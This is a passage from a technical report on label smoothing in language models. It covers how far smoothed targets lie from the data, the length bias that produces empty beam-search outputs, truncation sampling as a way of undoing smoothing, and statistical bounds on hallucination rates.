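Entropy minimisation suits a system that gives one answer that only has to pass a check. If a and b both lead to correct solutions, the model loses nothing by favouring a, and a more decisive model puts less probability on mistakes. Raising entropy suits a system that draws many answers and keeps the best, or a model that will later be trained with reinforcement learning, where a rarely sampled solution can still be found and rewarded. The results mostly fit this division. TOFU solved more problems at least once but got fewer individual answers right, and the token-masking method of Liu and colleagues gained far more over 32 attempts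 than on one. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single attempts, so it remains open whether minimising entropy helps when a system samples many answers.

CurioSFT is an exception because it raised entropy and improved average accuracy over eight sampled answers, from 48.5% to 51.0%. It may avoid much of the harm of a uniform bonus because it raises entropy mainly where the model is already uncertain. These studies are only loosely comparable, since none trains the same model on the same data with both an entropy bonus and an entropy penalty.

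Neither rewarding nor penalising entropy suits a model meant to reproduce the frequencies in the data, such as one that simulates how often people choose each of several replies. GEM makes the probabilities of a and b closer than their frequencies in the data, entropy minimisation moves them further apart, and only maximum likelihood keeps the ratio at two to one.

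## How far the smoothed distribution lies from the data

A model that perfectly fits label-smoothed data predicts p̃ = (1−ε)p + εu instead of p, where u is the uniform distribution over the K tokens in the vocabulary. The distance between p̃ and p depends only on ε, K and the shape of p, and the formulas are the same whether p is the true distribution or the empirical one. The distance is small for a single token but grows with the length of the text.

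### One prediction

Subtracting p from p̃ leaves ε(u − p). Smoothing therefore moves each token's probability a fraction ε of the way towards uniform, and the total variation distance is:

TV(p, p̃) = ε · TV(p, u)

In the five-token example, p is (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and TV(p, u) is 0.6. With ε = 0.1, smoothing moves 0.06 of the probability from a and b to c, d and e, which get 0.02 each.

The forward divergence has a simple upper bound. Smoothing takes a fraction ε of each token's probability and then adds something back, so p̃(y) is at least (1−ε)p(y) and the ratio p/p̃ is at most 1/(1−ε). Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over p gives:

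KL(p‖p̃) ≤ −ln(1−ε)

The bound holds for any smoothing distribution, not just u. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.105 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the divergence in the five-token example is 0.062 nats. The bound is almost exact when the vocabulary is large. If only m tokens can follow the context, p̃ gives them a total probability of 1 − ε + εm/K, and the divergence is at least minus the logarithm of that total. With 1,000 possible tokens out of 32,000, the divergence is between 0.102 and 0.105 nats. A better-informed smoothing distribution can make the divergence much smaller. The teacher that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8 produced a target of 0.98, which is 0.02 nats from the data.

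The reverse divergence, KL(p̃‖p), is infinite if p gives any token zero probability, because p̃ gives every token at least ε/K. The true distribution of language may contain tiny probabilities instead of zeros, in which case the reverse divergence is finite but depends mostly on how tiny they are. Suppose p is almost certain of one token out of 32,000 and ε is 0.1. If each of the other tokens has probability 10⁻¹², the reverse divergence is 1.40, and if each has 10⁻¹⁵, it is 2.09. The forward divergence is 0.105 in both cases, and no corpus is large enough to distinguish them.

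Smoothing also raises entropy. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so H(p̃) is at least (1−ε)H(p) + ε ln K. Since ln K is the highest possible entropy, H(p̃) exceeds H(p) unless p is already uniform. In the five-token example, the entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.90.

When a context occurs once, the gap between the observed token's score and any other token's score is ln(1 + K(1−ε)/ε). No context can have a larger gap, because every probability in p̃ lies between ε/K and 1 − ε + ε/K.

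Now take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ε = 0.1 and a context that occurs once, so that p̂ gives the observed token probability 1. The forward divergence is 0.105, essentially at its bound. An extra loss of 0.105 in every context multiplies perplexity by e^0.105, an increase of 11%. The table repeats the calculation for two smaller values of ε:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
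| Probability of the observed token | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Probability of each other token | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total variation from the data | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL, in nats | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Rise in perplexity | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gap between scores | 12.57 | 14.97 | 17.28 |
| Lowest possible smoothed loss | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.018 |

A tenfold reduction in ε brings the target ten times closer to the data but widens the gap between scores by only about 2.4.

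Researchers sometimes smooth two distributions just to keep the KL divergence between them finite. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) does this and shows that smoothing shrinks the total variation between them by exactly the factor 1−ε. The KL divergence changes more with ε. If two predictions are each certain of a different token in the 32,000-token vocabulary, smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 11.3, while ε = 0.001 gives 0.999 and 17.3. Price and colleagues object to such smoothed estimates of KL because they have no uniform guarantee of accuracy and depend on a setting that someone has to choose.

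### The loss floor

The lowest possible smoothed loss is the entropy of p̃. For a context that occurs once, with ε = 0.1 and K = 32,000, this entropy is 1.362 nats. Uncertainty about whether the token comes from the data or from u contributes 0.325 nats, and uncertainty about which token u produces contributes ε ln K, or 1.037 nats. The second part grows with the vocabulary, so the same ε with 256,000 tokens gives a minimum loss of 1.57 nats.

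Training losses with and without smoothing are therefore not comparable. Suppose one model matches the smoothed target exactly and another, trained without smoothing, gives the observed token a probability of 0.5. The first has a higher loss (1.36 against 0.69) but a lower perplexity on the observed token (1.11 against 2). Using the smoothed loss for both models is also misleading, because a model that gives the observed token a probability of 0.999999 fits the data almost perfectly but has a smoothed loss of 2.42, higher than the first model's 1.36.

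The lowest achievable training loss depends on ε. On real text, subtracting this minimum would require the text's entropy, which is unknown, so the fair comparison is each model's unsmoothed loss on the same text.

### From one token to a text

By the chain rule, the divergences at each token add up along a text. For texts of T tokens this gives:

KL(p‖p̃) ≤ −T ln(1−ε)

With ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the divergence is at most 10.5 nats. If at most 1,000 of the 32,000 tokens can follow any context, it is also at least 10.2 nats, so it grows almost exactly in proportion to length. *VeriCache* (2026) derives the same kind of growth for lossy compression of the data that a model stores while generating text. The total divergence grows at least linearly with length whenever the average per step stays above a fixed positive value. Perplexity is an average per token, so it rises by the same 11% at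 any length.

Sampling a token from p̃ means drawing from p with probability 1−ε and from the whole vocabulary at random with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, a 100-token sample contains ten random tokens on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003, or one in 38,000. The negative natural log of this probability is 10.5 nats. Nearly all of the random tokens will be wrong, because few of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary fit any given context. They also become context for later tokens, and the data may not cover the contexts that result.

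Since p̃ gives every text at least (1−ε)ᵀ times its probability under p, the total variation between the two text distributions is at most 1 − (1−ε)ᵀ. It nearly reaches this bound when few tokens fit each context. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves a more general upper bound, the expected sum of the total variations at each token. For ε = 0.001 and 100 tokens, that sum is 0.1, close to the 0.095 given by 1 − (1−ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.1 it is 10, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

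| 100-token text | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, in nats | 10.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected number of random tokens | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no random token | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Total variation from the data | 0.99997 | 0.63 | 0.095 |

As Price and colleagues point out, the total variation distance between two distributions limits how much the results of any test can differ between them. If a checker passes or fails each text, smoothing with ε = 0.001 can lower the pass rate for 100-token texts by at most 9.5 percentage points, but with ε = 0.1 there is effectively no limit.

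The distance from the data depends roughly on the product of ε and the text length. It is about the same for 1,000-token texts with ε = 0.001 as for 100-token texts with ε = 0.01. For a 10,000-token text to have a 90% chance of containing no random token, ε would have to be about 0.00001, which is 10,000 times smaller than the usual setting.

Mixing in whole texts avoids this growth. If a fraction ε of the training texts come from another source and the rest stay intact, the bound −ln(1−ε) applies once to the entire text. With ε = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.105 nats at any length, and 90% of samples are texts from p.

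### What a trained network reaches

These figures describe the target of training, which a network with limited capacity and training time reaches only roughly. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on 1,000 categories with ε = 0.1, for which the ideal gap between scores is 9.1. On validation images, the gap between the highest score and the average of the others varied from image to image but was centred on 9.1, with fewer extreme values than in a classifier trained without smoothing.

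Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, explain this spread for linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the input features. A single set of weights determines the scores of all the examples, so the scores generally cannot all be ideal at once. Training gathers them as tightly around the ideal as the data allow. Changing the strength of the smoothing mostly changed the size of the weights and hardly changed their direction. It therefore changed the scores but had little effect on accuracy, which depends only on the direction.

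The softmax bottleneck also constrains language models. They compute K scores from a hidden vector of d numbers, and d is usually much smaller than K. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a table of the model's log-probabilities across many contexts therefore has rank at most d+1, so every column is a combination of the same d+1 patterns. Smoothed targets can have a much higher rank. For example, if 32,000 contexts are each followed with certainty by a different token, their smoothed targets form a table of rank 32,000. For d = 2,048, the low-rank approximation theorem that Finlayson and colleagues cite implies a root-mean-square error of at least 0.07 nats in the log-probabilities. Training cannot reduce the error below this, although it is small compared with a gap of 12.57.

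Limits on the size of the weights can also prevent a network from matching the smoothed target. Huang and colleagues derive the lowest entropy that an output layer can produce, given limits on its weights and on the hidden vector. The lowest-entropy prediction has the same shape as the label-smoothed target, with one favoured token and equal scores for all the others. In the worked case, the network cannot become as confident as the target if these limits keep the largest possible gap between the favoured token's score and the others below 12.57. Models with small hidden vectors and large vocabularies are the most likely to have this problem.

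### Undoing the mixture

If ε and s are known, rearranging the definition of the mixture recovers the original distribution:

p = (p̃ − εs) / (1−ε)

In the worked case, subtracting three millionths from every token's probability and dividing by 0.9 gives 1 for the observed token and 0 for the rest. For a trained network, the formula applies to q, which only approximates p̃. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, found that translation models give some tokens a probability below ε/K, which the formula turns negative. They replace the negative values with zero and rescale the rest to sum to one.

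Setting negative values to zero introduces a new error. Suppose a network gives the observed token a probability of 0.9, as intended, but gives half of the other tokens one millionth each and the rest 5.25 millionths each. These average to the intended 3.125 millionths, so the positive and negative errors cancel before clipping. Clipping removes the negative errors but leaves the positive ones, which hold 3.6% of the probability after rescaling. A 100-token sample would still contain between three and four wrong tokens on average, compared with ten before the correction.

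The formula also magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare but legitimate tokens. If a token's true probability is one in a million, its smoothed probability is about four in a million, most of which comes from u. A 10% error in the network's estimate becomes a 45% error after the subtraction.

Liang and colleagues found that the correction is incomplete. They trained English–German models with and without label smoothing and, for each sentence, added up the probabilities of the 200 best translations found by a search. The average total was 0.097 without smoothing and 0.031 with it. Subtracting ε/K, the theoretically correct amount, raised the smoothed model's total to 0.067, which closed a little over half of the gap. Subtracting ten times as much raised it to 0.096. The pattern was nearly the same for English–French. The larger subtraction presumably removes more of the leftover error,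 but also some legitimate tokens with very low probabilities.

Another approach is to build the inversion into training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) does this for data whose labels contain random errors at known rates. If the errors are uniform with probability ε, the corrected loss for an observed token y is:

(−ln q(y) − ε H(u, q)) / (1−ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random errors, equals the ordinary loss on clean data. It amounts to label smoothing with a negative weight, and according to the paper it can fall below zero. For a context that occurs only once, the loss has no lower bound, because lowering the scores of the unobserved tokens always reduces it.

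If s is unknown, only a cruder correction is possible. Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model underestimates log-probabilities by at most δ, it overestimates any probability by at most 1 − e^(−δ). For a mixture, δ is −ln(1−ε), so the largest overestimate is ε. With ε = 0.1, discarding every token below 0.1 would remove all the impossible tokens, but also every legitimate token below that threshold. If s is known to be uniform, the safe threshold falls to ε/K, about three millionths.

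*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) extends the idea to neural language models in general. It treats each prediction as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, with an unknown weight that varies by context. If the nearly uniform part has a weight of at most 20% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a token that cannot occur can have a probability of at most about four millionths. The probability cutoffs the paper suggests for generating text are around 0.0003 to 0.0009, roughly a hundred times higher. This suggests that much of the probability models put on bad tokens does not come from a nearly uniform component, so subtracting such a component would not remove it.

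## What smoothing does to generated text

Label smoothing harms both random sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, and search, which looks for the single most probable text. With ε = 0.1, a sampler draws one token in ten uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. Search avoids these tokens because each one is very improbable. But smoothing lowers the probability of a long text more than that of a short one, so search favours outputs that are too short.

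### Two kinds of noise

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) illustrates how noise of the kind label smoothing adds can introduce errors into samples but not into the most probable text. Its example starts with a uniform distribution over good 100-word stories and adds noise that misspells each word with probability 1/10. A sampled story has ten errors on average, and about three stories in 100,000 have none. (The paper gives the chance of no errors as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word has one.) The most probable story still has no errors, because replacing any word with a misspelling lowers the story's probability.

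Noise that always takes the same few forms can change the most probable text while hardly affecting samples. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally probable good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contain one of ten equally probable bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the bad outputs become the most probable texts once the noise rate exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. At a noise rate just above that, a sampler would practically never produce one. If there were only 20 good abstracts, the noise rate would have to exceed 1/3 before the bad outputs became the most probable.

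The empty text is the simplest output of this second kind. There is only one empty text, and the model produces it with a single token, the end-of-text marker.

### The length penalty

Liang and colleagues derive the effect of label smoothing on search from the formula for the smoothed target. Smoothing multiplies the probability of each token that fits its context by about 1−ε, so for a text of T tokens:

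ln p̃(text) ≈ ln p(text) + T ln(1−ε)

With ε = 0.1, each token lowers the text's score by a further 0.105. This doesn't affect greedy decoding, because mixing in the uniform distribution leaves the tokens in the same order at each step. Beam search, however, keeps the k best partial texts at each step, where k is the beam size, and compares texts of different lengths at the end, so the penalty matters more as the beam widens.

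Smoothing lowers the score of every token, so the empty output, which contains only the end marker, is penalised once. The smoothed target also gives the end marker a probability of at least ε/K at the first position. For K = 32,000 and ε = 0.1, Liang and colleagues calculate that a translation of 121 tokens must score below the empty output, even if every word would have probability 1 without smoothing. The limit is lower in practice because more than one word is usually possible. If the loss before smoothing is 0.4 per token, the empty output scores higher than translations of about 25 tokens or more, even when its probability is only ε/K.

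### Empty translations

Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne, who used exact search on an English–German test set and found that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, asked why, since the training data contain no empty translations. They trained transformers on 4.5 million English–German and 19.2 million Chinese–Japanese sentence pairs, in both directions, with ε at 0 and at 0.1. They then translated 200 test sentences per direction with a beam of 512. In each cell below, the first figure is without label smoothing and the second with it. The last column divides the loss of the empty output by the loss per token, which gives the length at which an average reference translation starts to lose:

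| Direction | Empty outputs | Loss per token, reference translation | Loss of the empty output | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 43.0%, 52.5% | 0.40, 0.51 | 8.94, 9.41 | 22, 18 |
| English–German | 42.5%, 52.5% | 0.38, 0.48 | 9.47, 9.65 | 25, 20 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 2.0%, 3.0% | 0.61, 0.72 | 12.78, 11.78 | 21, 16 |
| Chinese–Japanese | 0.5%, 1.0% | 0.47, 0.57 | 12.95, 11.97 | 28, 21 |

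The loss per token rose by 0.10 or 0.11 in all four directions, close to the 0.105 that Liang and colleagues later derived. In the paper's example, a 20-word English translation has a loss of 8.0 without smoothing, lower than the empty output's 8.94. With smoothing, the translation's loss is 10.2, higher than the empty output's 9.41.

Smoothing made the empty output more probable only between Chinese and Japanese. The guaranteed minimum probability for a vocabulary of about 30,000 corresponds to a loss of 12.6. Without smoothing, the Chinese–Japanese models gave the empty output a probability slightly below that minimum, so smoothing raised it. The English–German models gave it a probability far above the minimum, so their extra empty outputs came from the lower probability of normal translations. Between Chinese and Japanese, empty outputs increased by only two sentences and one sentence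 out of 200, which is too few to count as evidence.

Label smoothing also explains only some of the empty outputs, since over 40% of the English–German outputs were empty without it. Shi and colleagues attribute the rest to the use of the same end marker for sentences of every length. Because the marker is shared, what the network learns about stopping at other positions partly carries over to the first. This effect should be stronger where the length of a translation is harder to predict. To test this, they removed English–German training pairs with unusual lengths and trained without label smoothing. The share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% when they kept the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length, and to 1% when they kept 50%.

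They then gave each sentence length its own end marker, 512 in all, and trained with label smoothing. Empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German–English and to 2% for English–German. But they also exempted the new markers from label smoothing, so the experiment probably removed the empty output's guaranteed minimum probability as well as the sharing of one marker between lengths.

### Output layers that can give zero

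Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, addressed the same problem by replacing the softmax with entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero. In the version they used for translation, the square roots of two non-zero probabilities differ by half the difference in scores. A token that scores at least 2 higher than every other therefore gets probability 1. With only two tokens and a gap of 2, softmax would still give the lower-scoring token a probability of 12%.

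Ordinary label smoothing cannot work with an entmax model, because the penalty KL(u‖q) is infinite if any token has probability zero. Peters and Martins instead use the smoothed target in the entmax loss. The gradient is again the model's probability minus the target's.

They trained models on 200,000 to 610,000 sentence pairs, three times for each setting, and counted how often the empty output was more probable than the translation that a beam of 5 had found:

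| Direction | Softmax, ε = 0 | Softmax, ε = 0.1 | Entmax, ε = 0 | Entmax, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 8.1% | 22.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| English–German | 13.0% | 30.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Japanese–English | 23.1% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| English–Japanese | 14.4% | 31.2% | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Romanian–English | 9.1% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| English–Romanian | 4.3% | 47.2% | 0.9% | 44.1% |

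Entmax alone nearly eliminated the problem, but adding label smoothing brought much of it back in four translation directions. Results for smoothed entmax also varied widely between runs, and for Japanese–English the standard deviation was larger than the mean. This may be partly because the smoothed target is very close to the point where entmax assigns zero probability. At ε = 0.1 the ideal gap between scores is 1.89, and a gap of 2 gives the lower-scoring token zero probability, so a small error in the scores can determine whether a bad token gets nonzero probability.

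Among the softmax models, those with ε = 0.1 still had the highest BLEU with a beam of 5. A narrow beam rarely keeps the empty output until the end of the search, so the usual test of a translation system favours smoothing and does not reveal this problem. Entmax without smoothing beat the smoothed softmax in five of the six translation directions.

### Correcting the length bias

Liang and colleagues left training alone and corrected the probabilities during decoding, using the subtraction described in the previous section. They trained transformers with ε = 0.1 to translate English into four languages. These are the BLEU scores:

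| Target language | Beam 4, smoothed | Beam 200, unsmoothed | Beam 200, smoothed | Beam 200, after subtracting ε/K | Beam 200, after subtracting 1,000 ε/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| German | 40.0 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| French | 39.1 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 26.5 |

Subtracting the theoretically derived term improved results in every case, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. But the case against label smoothing is weaker than the derivation suggests. At a beam of 200, models trained without smoothing were clearly better only for German and Chinese, and models trained without it also lost between 0.8 and 3.8 points when the beam widened from 4 to 200. For German, unsmoothed models did worse on short sentences and better on long ones, as expected if smoothing imposes a penalty proportional to length.

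The much larger subtraction worked best or nearly best at the wide beam, and results from Shi and colleagues may explain why. Their smoothed German–English model gave the end marker a probability of about 0.00008 at the first position, some 25 times ε/K. Subtracting ε/K would hardly change that, but subtracting a thousand times as much rules out the empty output. If the models of Liang and colleagues were similar, most of the extra gain came from removing a fault that label smoothing had not caused.

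### Larger models

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters to find their most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, had an empty most probable response for 70.7% of them. The rate was lower for two versions fine-tuned on complete responses, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output".

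This explanation of empty outputs does not require label smoothing. As the expected answer gets longer, the number of acceptable answers grows and the probability of each shrinks exponentially. In a Chinese–English translation model, the probability of the empty output also fell with length, but only moderately. LLaMA's non-empty responses were mostly answers to factual questions with one right answer.

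For translation and story completion, Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. These texts were nearly always fluent when they were long enough to be a complete sentence. Dividing a text's score by its length, the usual remedy in translation, corrects only for brevity. It would not stop a model from repeating its input, as LLaMA's most probable responses often did.

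### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Random sampling has the opposite weakness. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four, smoothed with the uniform distribution. When the model draws a token that never followed those four in the training data, the next context is also new, so the model can predict only from the uniform distribution. The sample then turns into a string of unrelated words, whereas samples from an unsmoothed 5-gram model stay locally coherent.

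Truncation sampling deletes the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the rest. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p, often 0.95. Hewitt and colleagues interpret truncation as an attempt to recover the tokens that the true distribution allows. To their picture of each prediction as the true distribution mixed with a nearly uniform one, they add the assumption that the nearly uniform part has less weight when the true distribution is spread out. A token that cannot occur then has a probability of at most a constant times e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the true distribution. The model's own entropy stands in for H in the rule they derive, called η-sampling, which deletes every token that does not exceed:

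min(t, √t · e^(−H))

With t = 0.0009, the cut-off is 0.0009 in contexts with an entropy below 3.5 nats. At higher entropies it falls, reaching 0.00007 at 6 nats, the entropy of a choice among about 400 equally likely tokens. Hewitt and colleagues say their assumption about entropy is probably their most tenuous.

η-sampling can keep more words than top-p when the model is confident. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that word, while η-sampling keeps several names. This is an advantage for open-ended text, but in a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while η-sampling allowed other words.

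The sampling methods were tested on four sizes of GPT-2 and tuned by MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones. For GPT-2 small, untruncated sampling scored 0.59, top-p 0.874 and η-sampling 0.880, so nearly all the gain came from truncation itself. Given the opening of a document and the last 70 tokens of two long continuations, people preferred η-sampling in 53% of 294 comparisons and top-p in 40%. In a stress test on prompts that ended in a phrase repeated several times, GPT-2 XL kept repeating itself in 27% of completions with top-p and 12% with η-sampling. A fixed cut-off with no entropy term did slightly better, at 11%, so this test does not support the assumption about entropy.

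In a label-smoothed model, the uniform part normally gives each token a probability far below either cut-off, so truncation removes nearly all of the random tokens from a sample, along with some rare but legitimate ones.

### Where the probability of unseen text goes

Uniform smoothing is an inefficient way to give probability to valid unseen text because it spreads the added probability equally over all tokens, whether or not they fit the context. If 1,000 of 32,000 tokens fit, only about 3% of the added probability goes to them.

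Neural networks also spread probability over unseen text without explicit smoothing. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured how that probability is distributed. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as an artificial language with known probabilities. They then trained new networks on a million sentences from this language and compared the known probabilities of 500,000 other sentences with those the new networks gave.

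The new networks underestimated the probabilities of most test sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of log(q/p) over texts from the language, where p is the true probability and q is the model's, equals −KL(p‖q) and can never be positive. But the error was much worse for rare sentences. By about the fifth pass through the data, the network matched the true probabilities of both common and rare training sentences almost perfectly, but the errors on new sentences remained. Training on 30 million sentences reduced these errors, but they eventually levelled off.

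To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues altered the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens, making up to 30 changes to each sentence. The model's probability estimates were about right after a few changes and too high after more. The model therefore assigned too much probability to ill-formed text and too little to rare valid text. The errors were larger for languages with lower entropy, as one would expect from a model that spreads probability too evenly. Label smoothing also makes a model spread probability more evenly.

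### Facts that appear once

Well-formed text can still be false. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. They assume that the training data are true, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that the data give no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. Their bound for the rate of false statements is, leaving out terms that are small for large corpora:

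false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

The first term of the bound is the Good–Turing estimate of how often new facts will appear. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must reserve about that much probability for unseen facts. It cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and far more are false, so most of this probability goes to false statements. If half of the posts about people's lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else in the training data, about half of the model's statements about people's lunches will be invented. The bound does not imply errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where the model can learn the rule.

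*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Suppose a training set of 100 million examples contains questions about birthdays, and 20% of the examples are the only ones that answer their question. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the small correction terms in the bound total about 2 percentage points, so the model's error rate on such questions is at least 18% minus its miscalibration. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get close to this limit.

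The argument that maximum likelihood produces calibration relies on rescaling probabilities. If the model gives too much or too little total probability to the responses it rates above some probability threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor other than 1 lowers the loss, so training has not finished. With label smoothing, the same argument makes the model match the smoothed distribution p̃ instead of the data distribution p. This counts as miscalibration and weakens the lower bound on errors, but it doesn't make the model more truthful, because the probability moves towards text outside the data.

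Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, bound the rate of false statements without assuming calibration, using only the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the expected rate of false statements is at least that probability times 1 − F/U, where F is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of unseen ones. For birthdays, F/U is at most 1/364, so at least 99.7% of the probability on unseen statements is on false ones, however the model distributes it. Label smoothing can make the probability on unseen statements large. A model that had memorised ten-token statements and then matched its smoothed targets exactly would produce at least one random token in 65% of its samples.

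Truncation removes those insertions but not invented birthdays, because a model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 0.27%, three times the highest cut-off in the η-sampling example.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about unseen statements, which fails wherever a model can generalise. Das and Srivastava tested the result in a case where the assumption fails only mildly, using n-gram models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether the generated texts could be reviews. For every judge, the rate of texts that failed this test closely followed the rate of new texts as the context length varied. However, n-gram models generalise poorly, and the paper leaves open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the question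 without probabilities and shows that some collections of languages are learnable only if the generator may keep making errors, and that others are not learnable at any error rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound by controlling how often each fact occurs. They trained bigram models on 10,000 film records, each listing details such as an actor, a director and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%.

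They also deliberately made models miscalibrated. While fine-tuning a small T5 model on invented biographies, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. False statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly where it was before the change. Ordinary training kept improving accuracy but left the rate of false statements high. In this report's terms, the repeated examples are a smoothing distribution with a weight of about a third, concentrated on text the model has already seen. Label smoothing does the reverse, spreading probability over text the model has not seen.

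The effect of repeating facts during training depended on the architecture. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained with repetition may keep returning to the repeated facts when it writes freely.

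## Does smoothing improve predictions on new text?

Smoothing lowers perplexity when a model has seen few examples of what follows each context, and the gain shrinks as examples accumulate. Theory predicts this for counting models, and smoothing lowered perplexity by 3 to 7% in a small transformer trained on about two million tokens. Fine-tuning studies usually measure accuracy instead, and label smoothing has sometimes raised it slightly and sometimes lowered it slightly.

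### How many examples a context needs

Like the training loss, the logarithm of test perplexity is a weighted average over contexts. Balasundaram and colleagues show that a context x contributes:

H(t(·|x)) + KL(t(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

Here t(·|x) gives the frequencies of the tokens that follow x in the test text. The entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering perplexity means better estimating the next-token distribution after each context. A long context usually occurs only once in a test text, in which case its entropy is zero and the divergence is the whole loss.

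Suppose a context occurs n times in the training text, and the tokens that follow it are n independent draws from the true distribution p over K tokens. Raw frequencies then have infinite expected KL loss for any n. A token with probability p(y) is missing from the sample with probability (1−p(y))ⁿ, and a single missing token makes the divergence infinite. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, about 368 are missing after 1,000 draws. After 25,000 draws, the chance that any is missing is about one in 73 million, but the expected loss is still infinite because the loss is infinite in those rare cases.

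Adding constants to the counts makes the loss finite. For large n, the lowest worst-case loss any estimator can achieve is about (K−1)/(2n). A variant of add-λ smoothing, in which the constant depends on the token's count, achieves it.

The formula comes from approximating KL(p‖q) as half the sum of (q−p)²/p over all tokens, which is accurate when q is close to p. The observed frequency of a token varies around its true probability with variance p(1−p)/n, so each token contributes (1−p)/(2n) on average, and the K contributions add up to (K−1)/(2n). The added constants hardly change this sum, but they matter for tokens expected to occur only a few times, where the approximation fails.

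The formula is also unreliable for small samples. For K = 1,000 and n = 50 it gives 10 nats, although a uniform prediction is at most 6.9 nats from the true distribution.

### When a second distribution helps

Suppose a second distribution s is within KL distance Δ of p. The loss of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the losses of its two parts. That average is lowest with all the weight on the better part, so the best upper bound it gives on the mixture's loss is the smaller of (K−1)/(2n) and Δ. With K = 1,000 and Δ = 0.02, s has the lower bound until the context has occurred about 25,000 times.

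This guarantee comes from choosing one source, not from mixing them. The approximation above suggests that mixing does better. Write V for (K−1)/(2n), and let s be exactly Δ from p. The errors in the counts average out to zero, so with weight ε on s the expected loss is about (1−ε)²V + ε²Δ. It is lowest at ε = V/(V+Δ), which is the same as:

ε = r/(n+r), with r = (K−1)/(2Δ)

This weight has the same form as in add-λ smoothing, and here r is about 25,000. The weights that Balasundaram and colleagues use on natural text, inversely proportional to each source's estimated error, follow the same rule. The table gives approximate losses in nats for K = 1,000 and Δ = 0.02:

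| Occurrences of the context | Counts alone | s alone | Best mixture | Weight on s in the best mixture | Fixed weight of 0.1 on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
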